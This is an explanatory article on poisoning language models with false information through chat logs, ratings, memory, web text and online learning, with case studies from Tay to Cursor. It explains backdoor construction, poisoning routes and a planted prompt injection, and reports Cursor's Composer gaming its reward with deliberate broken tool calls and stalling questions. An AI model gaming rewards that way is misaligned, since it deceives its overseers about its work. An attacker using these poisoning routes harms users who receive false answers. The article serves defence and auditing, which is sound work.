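# Poisoning language models with false information through prompts, user feedback and continual learning

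## How false input can become something a model has learned

Some AI systems keep learning after release from what people type, rate, publish or ask them to remember, and anyone who can supply that material can try to teach them something false. An early and much-cited case is Tay, a chatbot imitating a 19-year-old American woman, which Microsoft's research arm and Bing search team released on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Snopes (2016) quoted Tay's website as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within hours Tay was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. A system can produce a false or vile sentence without having learned anything, so the usual conclusion that Twitter users taught Tay to hate may well be wrong.

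The users' actions are fairly clear from a timeline that Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, pieced together on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11 in the morning, users of the message board 4chan began baiting Tay more or less at random, and for some hours they got little more than laughs. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on a command that Tay obeyed, "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. From then on anybody could dictate a sentence, wait for Tay to post it, and share a screenshot that left out the dictation.

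Microsoft's own statements leave it unclear whether Tay learned its offensive responses or only repeated them. One, reproduced in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), attributed them to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Another, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", which could mean only that users dictated text for Tay to repeat. Peter Lee, the head of research, then apologised in a blog post, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Lee's post admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but Thomas complained that it never acknowledged the repeat command.

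Sources disagree about how much Tay learned from its users and how much it only repeated. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the blogger Davi Ottenheimer examined tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost all the offensive ones. The Verge also attributed many of the worst tweets to copying, but found some odd ones that nobody had dictated. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) cited the same reply as its example of Tay absorbing what trolls had taught it. The American non-profit MITRE classifies Tay as a case of poisoned training data in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and describes the bot repeating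 the offensive language, unprompted, to innocent users.

Thomas also wrote at first that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and become reusable, but he withdrew the claim after searching for later reuse and finding none. He thought the Gervais line looked like the work of a bot stitching together fragments of a large body of text, which it would do with or without trolls. This explanation fits the record at least as well as the claim that Tay learned from users, since within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a "cult" and posted "i love feminism now". To prove learning, an account would need to show Tay repeating one user's sentence to a different user who had not asked for it. None of these accounts does, and Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code.

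His post includes a better example, from a hobbyist whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after going live. The hobbyist used the logs to trace the change to one vitriolic person. Months later, the bot still occasionally produced racist messages. The hobbyist could identify the source because the logs provided *provenance*, a record of where a piece of data came from, who supplied it and when.

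### Weights, context and persistent memory

Today's chatbots run on language models. A language model is in effect a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The numbers inside the formula are called *weights*. Training sets the weights by running text through the model and adjusting each one slightly to make the right continuation more likely. They then stay fixed until someone trains the model again, so answering a question uses the weights without changing them.

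The *context* is the text the model reads for one conversation or task, including the operator's instructions, the messages so far, and any documents or search results. Suppose a user falsely tells a chatbot that tomatoes ripen faster beside a playing radio. The chatbot may go along with this for the rest of the conversation, because the sentence is in the context each time the model generates a word. The same can happen if the user only asks which station works best. That question has a *false premise*, an untrue claim built into the question.

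If a chatbot has fixed weights and no saved memory, telling it something does not change it for any user, including the one who told it, although many people suppose it changes for everyone. A false claim about tomatoes, for example, is gone when the conversation ends, and the next person who asks about them gets the answer they would have got anyway.

*Persistent memory* consists of notes that the system stores outside the weights and adds to the context of later conversations, so false information from one conversation can reappear in another, usually only for the same user. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes an attacker who gets instructions or preferences into an agent's memory from one who only influences the current thread. A collection of documents that the chatbot searches before answering works much like memory and also leaves the weights unchanged, but a false document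 in it can reach every user whose question retrieves it.

A conversation can affect a model's weights only if an operator saves it and trains on it. Saved conversations can enter at several stages of training.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. *Continual pre-training* later repeats this on newly collected text, so a page published today can still affect an existing model. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, and these may come from real conversations. In *preference tuning*, people compare or rate replies, and training makes the approved ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. An attacker can introduce a claim at this stage through votes alone, without writing any training text. In reinforcement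 learning from use, the system tries out replies, software scores them by what happens next, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some operators run this loop on live user behaviour. Each stage produces a new *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model's weights at that point in training.

### What counts as data poisoning

*Data poisoning* means supplying material that a system will learn from in order to teach it something false or harmful. Published definitions vary in scope. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes any attack on the training or fine-tuning phase, and criticizes researchers' inconsistent use of the word "poisoning". OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), part of a widely used list of security risks, also includes attacks on the data that a system converts into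 numerical vectors for searching. MITRE, as above, extends the word to memory and context. Readers told that a model has been "poisoned" therefore need to check whether the attack changed the model's weights, some stored text or one conversation.

*Prompt injection* is a different attack, though the two can occur together. It involves placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a harmless example. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a line on his own website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Microsoft's Copilot included this in its results about him. The instruction worked without any retraining because a search brought the page into the context, and it would stop working once the page no longer came up. If Riedl had published a false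 biography instead, the page would have contained a false claim but no instruction. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* allows for both false claims and instructions in the documents that an attacker plants for an agent to retrieve.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, gives data poisoning and prompt injection separate entries. OWASP does too, but its poisoning page lists prompt injection as one way to carry out the attack. The distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. An operator can deal with an injected instruction by removing the text, but once a claim is in the model's weights, removing the text it came from doesn't remove the claim.

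Falsehoods can also arise without an attacker. Models generate false statements that nobody supplied, and users make honest mistakes, which can enter training just as lies do. If the gardener who believes in the radio and the prankster who invented it submit the same sentence, training on it has the same effect on the weights. Intent does change the pattern of the input, because a prankster can open more accounts, coordinate the wording and try again after a failure, which most mistaken gardeners won't do.

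Much of the research on poisoning concerns something other than false facts, namely hidden triggers, or backdoors. Fendley and colleagues describe the basic construction. Take a training example consisting of an input *x* and the correct output *y*. The attacker applies a trigger function *T* to the input, for instance adding the meaningless string "cf", and a label-changing function *L* to the output. The victim then trains on the pair (*T*(*x*), *L*(*y*)) among many clean ones. If the attack works, the finished model *f* behaves like this:

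- *f*(*x*) ≈ *y* on ordinary inputs
- *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≈ *L*(*y*) when the trigger is present

When an attacker plants a false fact, *T* leaves the input unchanged, which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger. The attacker wants *f*(*x*) ≈ *L*(*y*) for anyone who asks a normal question about tomatoes.

A backdoor can leave every ordinary test result unchanged until the trigger appears, which is why OWASP warns that such changes are hard to test for. A tester can find a false fact by asking about the right subject, but has to think of that subject first. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* notes that the change in a poisoned model may be confined to particular topics, concepts or facts, so good scores on general tests offer little reassurance. Success rates measured with a trigger also do not carry over to false facts, because a rare string has almost no competing associations in the training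 data, whereas a claim about tomatoes competes with everything else that people have written about them.

### How much access the attacker has

The same false sentence is much more dangerous from some people than from others, depending on their access. The table lists them from least access to most.

| Attacker | What they control | What must happen before the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Their own messages, ratings and saved notes | The operator keeps this input and trains on it |
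| Group, or one person with many accounts | The same, in quantity and with agreed wording | As above, and the copies get past checks for duplicates and coordination |
| Web publisher | Pages that a crawler may collect | A crawler takes the page and the developer's filters let it through |
| Dataset publisher | A whole collection, questions and answers alike | A developer downloads it and trains on it |
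| Someone who can edit the training set | Any example and any label | The developer fails to notice |

MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers the fourth row, where the attacker may release either a new dataset or an altered copy of an existing open one. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* covers the last row, including cases where an intruder first breaks into the developer's systems. The table leaves out attackers who can change the weights directly or tamper with the training procedure. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and it doesn't require giving the model false input.

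Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows how the victim will train the model, which lets the researchers rehearse the attack and adjust it. A person typing into a chat window can't do this. A high success rate from the bottom of the table is therefore evidence that training can put a falsehood into the weights, but only weak evidence that an ordinary user could make that happen.

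### From one typed sentence to another user's answer

Weeks and Cheruvu (2023) studied how a malicious agent can make a chatbot abusive towards other users. In their design, the agent chats with a chatbot already in service, and its conversations are collected in a dataset with those of ordinary users. The operator retrains the chatbot on that dataset, and harmless users then receive toxic replies. Each of these steps would also have to succeed for a false claim to spread, including the claims about the radio and the tomatoes.

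1. The service records the conversation. If the user has opted out, or the operator keeps no logs, the matter ends here.
2. The operator selects the record for training. Most services have far more conversations than they can use, and they sample, filter and remove duplicates.
3. The record becomes an example that actually teaches the claim. In plain next-word training every sentence counts. In fine-tuning on conversations, developers often train the model to produce only the chatbot's side, so the user's sentence serves merely as context and the claim gets in only if the chatbot's reply endorsed it. A reply that corrected the user teaches the opposite. In preference tuning, the endorsing reply must also be the one that won approval.
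4. Training moves the weights far enough. This depends partly on the *poisoning ratio*, the share of training examples that are poisoned, and partly on how much correct text pulls the other way.
5. The change carries over to other wordings. A model might learn to complete the one sentence it saw and nothing more. The second user will ask what to do about green tomatoes in September, and will not mention a radio.
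6. The claim survives any later training and the operator's tests, and the operator releases that checkpoint.
7. The second user asks a relevant question, and nothing in the context, such as a search result on ripening, overrides what the weights favour.

Tay could post dictated tweets without any of this. A false note in persistent memory also skips steps 2 to 6, but it normally reaches only one person.

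Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others. A single attempt then has a 1 in 128 chance of success. An attacker can easily repeat the first step, but a thousand attempts are not a thousand independent chances, because a filter will probably treat most similar copies of the radio claim the same way. Repetition helps most at step 2, where selection is partly luck, and at step 4, where more copies change the weights more. The operator can intervene most easily before step 4, while the claim is still a line in a file that someone can find and delete. Afterwards it is a slight change spread across many of the model's weights.

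## Tracing where user input is kept and learned from

An operator can find out who could teach a system something false by listing every place where the system keeps what people give it. Most services have at least some of the five routes below, though the details may differ from the common arrangements described.

| Route | Who can write to it | When it takes effect | Who gets the changed answers | Review on the way | Undoing it |
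|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs reused for fine-tuning | Users whose settings allow training | At the next training run and release, often months later | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | Sampling and filters; people read a small part | Simple before training; afterwards the operator must retrain or go back to an older checkpoint |
| Explicit ratings, such as thumbs up or down | Anyone who clicks, often including users who have opted out of training | As for logs | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | As for logs, if the operator checks ratings at all | As for logs |
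| Inferred signals, such as accepted edits | Anyone whose actions the operator records | Within hours in the fastest documented cases | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | Mostly automatic tests of the new checkpoint | Going back to an older checkpoint, which also discards good changes |
| Persistent memory | The user, and sometimes whoever wrote the pages or emails that the assistant reads for that user | In the next conversation | Usually one user | Often none, unless the user looks | Deleting the note |
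| Public text collected for later training | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | After months or years, or at once if the system also searches the web | Users of every model trained on the page, whoever made it | The crawler's filters and removal of duplicates | Taking the page down leaves the collected copies in place |

According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, most developers of language models train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. A false claim in a chat log therefore tends to stay in storage for a while before it could affect a model. Signals inferred from users' behaviour deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because an operator can use them to update a model within hours, and the update then reaches every user.

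### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

For logs and ratings, the providers' published terms answer many of the questions in the table. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*), and sharing is on by default for both free and paid personal plans (OpenAI, *What if I want to keep my history on*). Google's equivalent setting for its Gemini assistant, Keep activity, is also on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), which is based on a check of Google's help pages in November.

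Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now has a much similar policy, but until August 2025 it trained only on the chats of users who had switched the setting on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presents it as a choice that new users make at sign-up and existing users in a pop-up window.

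The next table adds what happens when someone rates a reply and what changes for business customers. The Google entries come from the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the questions and answers beneath it, last updated in October 2026. Anthropic has two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for personal accounts and one for commercial accounts.

| Provider | Personal accounts | What a rating hands over | Business accounts |
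|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Possibly the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No training by default; an organisation can opt in |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it | The whole conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years and may train on | No training by default; ratings and bug reports are exceptions |
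| Google (Gemini) | Trains on chats while Keep activity is on | With Keep activity off, the rating and the last 24 hours of chats | Work and school accounts may have separate terms |

All these settings are meant to protect privacy by letting people keep their chats out of training. An attacker wants to be included and will leave the setting on. Widespread opting out could even help the attacker a little. Suppose 10 of a service's 10,000 users, or 0.1 per cent, are pushing a false claim. If half of the honest users opt out, those 10 are among 5,005 users whose chats the operator can use, or about 0.2 per cent.

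Human review is the biggest obstacle to poisoning that these terms describe. At Google, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether replies were low in quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models. If a reviewer replaces a reply that endorsed using a radio to ripen tomatoes, the training example will contain the correction. But reviewers can only correct falsehoods they recognise, and few people would question a wrong opening date for a small town's bridge, even though most would question the claim about the radio.

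The same privacy measures can make an attacker harder to trace. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Users have good reason to want this, but it removes some of the provenance information that the hobbyist in the Tay discussion relied on. Fifty approving ratings from one person may look like the views of fifty people. Any check for coordinated accounts has to happen before the company removes the identifiers.

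A user who enters a false claim and later regrets it may also be unable to withdraw it. Turning off training at Anthropic excludes the user's stored chats from future training runs, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the data stays in runs that have already started and in existing models. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because it no longer knows whose they are.

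An inventory should also include the smaller models around the main one. Anthropic may train its internal trust and safety models on conversations that its classifiers flag, whatever the user's setting. Hostile input could in principle distort these models without changing the chatbot's weights.

Persistent memory is the only route where users can remove much of the false information themselves. Eligible Gemini users can read, correct and delete a summary of what the assistant has stored about them. But Gemini can also draw on past chats and on connected services such as Gmail, and Google warns that deleting an email may take days to affect Gemini's behaviour. If a false claim arrived by email, the user may have to delete it in more than one place and wait for the deletions to take effect.

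### How Cursor trains on live use

Programmers who use an AI code editor can affect its training without writing a word to it, simply by keeping or rejecting what it suggests. Cursor, a company that makes such an editor, has published two accounts of training this way. The simpler system is Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

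0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so Tab gains by showing a suggestion only when that chance is above 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release each checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how many dishonest users it would take to change the model's behaviour. If honest users accept a poor suggestion 20 per cent of the time, training discourages it. If a fraction *f* of the people who see it are dishonest and always accept it, the overall rate becomes *f* + 0.2(1 − *f*), which passes 25 per cent once *f* exceeds 6.25 per cent, or one viewer in sixteen. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, so the exact figure means little, but the result depends on the attackers' share of the people who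 see that suggestion, which can be far larger than their share of all users. Manipulating a suggestion that thousands of people see every hour would take a large operation, while a few accounts might be enough for one that appears only in files using obscure software.

Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, learns from a wider range of behaviour. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle:

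1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, and software in the editor records how users respond to it.
2. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions and turns them into reward signals, which are scores for what the model did.
3. It calculates from the scores how to adjust all of the model's weights, and makes the adjustment.
4. It runs the updated model through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
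5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor has a technical reason to keep it short, since the method works best with data from the same version of the model that it is training. Older data make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. An operator who held each batch for a week of human review would lose much of the benefit. However, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch, which limits how much any one person can contribute.

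Cursor tested the result by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these rather small gains. None of the measures tests whether what the model wrote is true, and a false comment can stay in a program for years because nobody reads it.

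Composer also found two ways to raise its score without doing better work. It often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by scoring broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

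Jackson and colleagues are fairly relaxed about such episodes. They argue that real users with work to do won't put up with a model that cheats, so each exploit works as a bug report. This is reasonable for users who want working code, but not for someone who approves bad output on purpose, because that person will never complain. The post discusses the model gaming the reward signal but not hostile users. Cursor may well have undisclosed defences against them, but its account doesn't show that the loop would withstand an attack. Its monitoring caught a change that affected editing as a whole, but a false claim about one little-used piece of software might not change the overall editing figure enough for anyone to notice.

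Cursor may train on a user's prompts, code and editor actions if Privacy Mode is off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Turning Privacy Mode on closes this route, because Cursor then does not train on the customer's data.

### Documented learning and rumour

Tab and Composer are documented cases of a company using live user interactions to update a model's weights within hours. Reports about other systems need more careful reading, because "learns from its users" can describe anything from an automatic feedback loop to an engineer reading complaints.

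Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a slower kind of learning from users. Cursor trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had acquired Cursor by the time of the release in July 2026. The training data included trillions of tokens of interactions between Cursor's users, their code and their tools, so input from one product's users went into a model meant for finance and legal work as well as programming. The announcement does not describe Grok 4.5 as updating itself from live use or mention whether Composer's five-hour loop is still running.

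Cursor does report one accident relevant to undoing what a model has learned. An old snapshot of its own code got into the training data and gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, the same test that Composer's updates had to pass before release. Cursor knew exactly what data had got in, but called its exact impact unclear and removed it for future models. If the data were a stranger's false claim, an operator would first have to discover that it was there.

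*Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google announced over the summer of 2026 that it would train on data from users' search histories, Maps, Shopping, Translate and several other services. People who have never opened a chatbot may therefore contribute to a model through their searches. Anyone who refused had to give up their search history. On 30 November, Google promised a setting that would let users refuse training and keep their history, though it was unclear whether the setting would cover every service in the original plan.

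The claims that Grok learns continuously are weaker. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X, its developer xAI said that X's millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", CBS News reported. As with Tay, the company's loose wording leaves the mechanism unclear. The statement is consistent with staff reading public complaints and then retraining the model, and does not establish that posts change the weights automatically. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which concerns the context rather than learning.

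In early 2026 the website Aigazine described Grok 4.20 as going through a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting feedback, learning and validating. If this is right, an attacker's feedback might affect other users within about a week. But the description would equally fit a team that ships a revised version every week, with or without new weights. Until the developer publishes an account like Cursor's, an operator should treat the weekly cycle as rumour.

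### Who has a motive, and which route suits them

Pranksters want a quick result that they can show to their friends, and Tay gave them one within minutes. A training run that finishes months later appeals to them much less, although some will still click a thumbs up because it takes almost no effort. Pranksters are most likely to cause trouble for systems that answer in public, share memory between users or update within hours.

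Marketers need to plant only one narrow claim, such as that a certain brand of plant food is the best, and they have money and patience. Public web pages suit them because a page can influence search results now and training later. Persistent memory suits them too, and Microsoft has found companies planting notes there in their own favour. If a model learns from shopping and search data, marketers have another reason to buy fake clicks, since the clicks could also influence the model.

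States can wait years and publish in many languages, so public text suits them best. Some already run networks of propaganda sites whose text may reach models. States could also hire people to rate a model's replies, but the model's operator can close their accounts, while it has no power over a foreign website.

Activists against AI, unlike all of these, do not need anyone to believe a particular claim. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that wants to feed AI systems misleading or corrupted material until they become less useful, partly as an act of protest. Publishing on the open web suits activists who would rather not use a chatbot. Their aim is probably harder to achieve than the marketer's. A marketer only has to publish more pages about one brand of plant food than there are accurate ones, while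 making a model worse at everything would presumably take a large share of its training text, because unrelated falsehoods do not reinforce one another. The movement could still make models less accurate on subjects few people write about, which would harm whoever asked about them.

### A worked inventory

A hypothetical company sells greenhouse heaters with a two-year warranty. Its support assistant runs on a large provider's model, which the company reaches through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month. The false claim to trace is that the warranty lasts ten years. Any customer with a broken three-year-old heater has a reason to make that claim.

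The company should first check whether the provider trains on these conversations, because that would spread the claim furthest. Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's business terms, the provider does not do so by default, but someone may have changed that. OpenAI lets API customers share feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or their inputs and outputs, and a developer may have agreed to this during testing. The inputs would include whatever the company's customers typed.

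The company also fine-tunes its own copy of the model every three months. It selects 5,000 conversations that customers marked as resolved, out of about 120,000, and an employee reads 200 of those selected. Suppose that 60 of the 5,000 concern the length of the warranty, and that in 15 of those the assistant gave in and agreed to ten years. The poisoning ratio is then 0.3 per cent across the whole training set, but 25 per cent among the conversations about the length of the warranty. The employee's sample of 200 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 15.

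The "resolved" button makes this worse, even if nobody is dishonest. Customers who are told they have a ten-year warranty like the answer, so they are more likely to press the button than customers who are told the truth. The company also infers that a conversation succeeded if the customer does not return within a week, and a customer who believes the warranty lasts ten years may not return for a long time. Both signals favour the false answer, and the company would find this out only when customers made claims.

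Persistent memory holds notes on each customer. A note that a customer has a ten-year warranty affects only that customer's account, starting with the next conversation. Staff can delete the note, but they should also check whether anything copies it elsewhere, such as into the summary a human agent reads before approving a refund.

The last place is the company's public forum, which the assistant searches before it answers. Anyone with an email address can post there. A false post about warranties can reach every customer who asks about them as soon as the search index updates, without any training, and a moderator can remove it just as quickly. Other developers' crawlers may have copied it by then, and the company can't recall those copies. If the assistant repeats the post in conversations that customers mark as resolved, the claim also enters the quarterly training set, and deleting the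 post won't remove it from there.

To check that the list is complete, the company can use a test account to enter a harmless, unmistakable sentence into each input, such as "The company's first heater was named Gerald." A day later, and again when the next training file is ready, an employee searches every database, log, memory store and export for "Gerald". The inventory should list each place where the name appears and a person who can delete it from there. The employee should delete the test data before training begins.

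## Telling whether a model believes a false claim or is playing along

A company can find where a sentence has ended up by searching every database for "Gerald", but the search won't show whether a model now treats the sentence as true. One reply from the model rarely settles that either. Suppose a user asks which radio station ripens tomatoes fastest. The model may correct the user, answer as if writing fiction (particularly if the user began with "imagine a world in which music ripens fruit"), or accept the premise without comment and recommend a classical station.

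Users often want a model to go along with a false premise, because they are writing a story or asking a "what if" question, and a model that objected every time would be tiresome. But a model can produce the same words whether it is writing fiction or has accepted the claim without comment. A screenshot that leaves out "imagine a world" makes the model seem to hold a strange belief, much as the screenshots of Tay left out "repeat after me".

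Silent adoption matters to an operator because it misleads the current user and produces a reply that endorses the false claim. Without such a reply, fine-tuning on conversations usually can't spread the claim to other users.

### How often models accept false premises

Published 2026 rates of models going along with false claims run from under 3 per cent to 80 per cent, largely because researchers count different things. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. They tested six models as of December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when the models reasoned at length before answering, they failed to contradict 26 to 42 per cent of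 the false claims, and 37 to 70 per cent when the wording was most insistent. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points and made the wrong answers more confident.

The same researchers read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent of them, the model had expressed doubt in its written reasoning, and in 43 per cent the reasoning showed it selecting favourable evidence or misrepresenting the rest. Many of these failures therefore look more like playing along than ignorance.

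In medicine, a model can correct a patient's false assumption and still go along with it in the same reply. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In each case, the clinician had redirected the patient instead of answering the question as asked, because it rested on a mistaken or unsafe assumption. The researchers put 100 of these questions to five models. They scored whether each reply addressed a false assumption and, separately, whether it still gave help based on that assumption. They also repeated the test after giving the models a list of the false assumptions.

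| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Went along with it | Went along despite having the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies must have done both, since 88 and 73 add up to 161. In one example, a 67-year-old woman on insulin asks how to take a splinter out of a red toe. GPT-5 warns her not to try if the toe looks infected, and then explains how to do it. Evidently, a model can know that a premise is false and still answer as if it were true.

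In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates. They ran 1.2 million trials on five models that anyone can download, using 500 medical questions and one false claim for each. The models endorsed the claim in 2.5 per cent of trials when the user included it in the first message, and in 7.0 per cent when the user raised it to challenge a correct answer. Challenges from users who said they were physicians succeeded more often than those from laypeople (9.0 against 5.1 per cent). Citing several invented sources raised the rate in a first message but lowered it in a challenge, from 8.7 to 5.7 per cent. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the rate under challenge only from 7.8 to 6.3 per cent.

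The gap between 2.5 and 73 per cent has several likely causes. Ping and colleagues' users stated the false claim openly, while Sambara and colleagues' patients embedded it in a worried account of their symptoms. Clinicians had also already found the patients' questions misleading. Most importantly, Ping and colleagues counted a reply to a first message as resisting whenever it answered the medical question correctly, whatever else it said. The higher figures are more useful to an operator who wants to know how often users get bad advice. The lower ones better indicate how often a determined user can get a model to endorse a claim outright, although such a user can try many times and keep only the successful replies.

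Some newer models do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the test report that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April 2026, says the model rejected false premises 80.0 per cent of the time, against 76.0 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 56.7 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. On a test of nonsensical questions by Arena, which compares AI models, the rate of clear rejection ranged from 2 to 91 per cent across 88 model configurations, and Claude models took the top 11 places. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the improvement to late 2025, before which models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time. Nonsense is probably easier to catch than a plausible error such as a wrong warranty period.

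An operator could instruct a model to check every premise. However, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions rest on true premises, and that models told to fact-check each one tend to reject whatever they cannot prove. This would hurt a small company's customers more than most, because a general model can confirm very little about the company's products.

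### Belief depth and how to test it

If a model is only playing along with a claim, it should drop the claim when someone challenges it or tells it to answer in earnest. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned this idea into a set of tests. *Belief* here means a model's consistent tendency to answer and act as if a claim were true. *Belief depth* is how far a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally like real knowledge. One false claim they used is that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

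To test whether the claim spreads, the researchers set tasks that depend on it without mentioning it. They might ask the model to write code for a smart oven, or ask about a consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for rough numerical estimates, known as Fermi estimates. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

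The researchers tested whether the model would keep asserting the claim when challenged. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also gave it a passage containing the claim and asked it what was wrong with the passage. Finally, they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear replies. If *F* replies fit the false claim and *T* fit the truth, the score is

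belief rate = *F* / (*F* + *T*)

Leaving vague replies out of the score can make a weak effect look strong. If 6 replies out of 20 follow the false claim, 2 follow the truth and 12 are vague, the score is 75 per cent.

The last part of the definition concerns the model's internal states. On the way to each word, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Slocum and colleagues took the activations *h* at the end of a statement and fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates whether the model represents the statement as true:

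P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

They chose *w* and *b* to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied the formula to the implanted claims. A claim passes if the probe classifies the false version as true and the true version as false. They also fitted a stricter probe on implanted claims, searching for any single direction in the activations that would identify the false ones.

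### Implanting 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, in four classes of plausibility, one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the stricter probe on a smaller Llama model with 20 false facts. The last column of the table gives the results for training on documents, the most successful of their three methods.

| Class | Example | What contradicts it | Stricter probe after document training |
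|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has seen | Missed every false fact |
| Before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event | Missed three of five |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge | Caught them all |
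| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance (in reality, the square) | Basic science | Caught them all |

The first class is the weakest evidence of implanting anything, because the untrained model already found many of those claims plausible.

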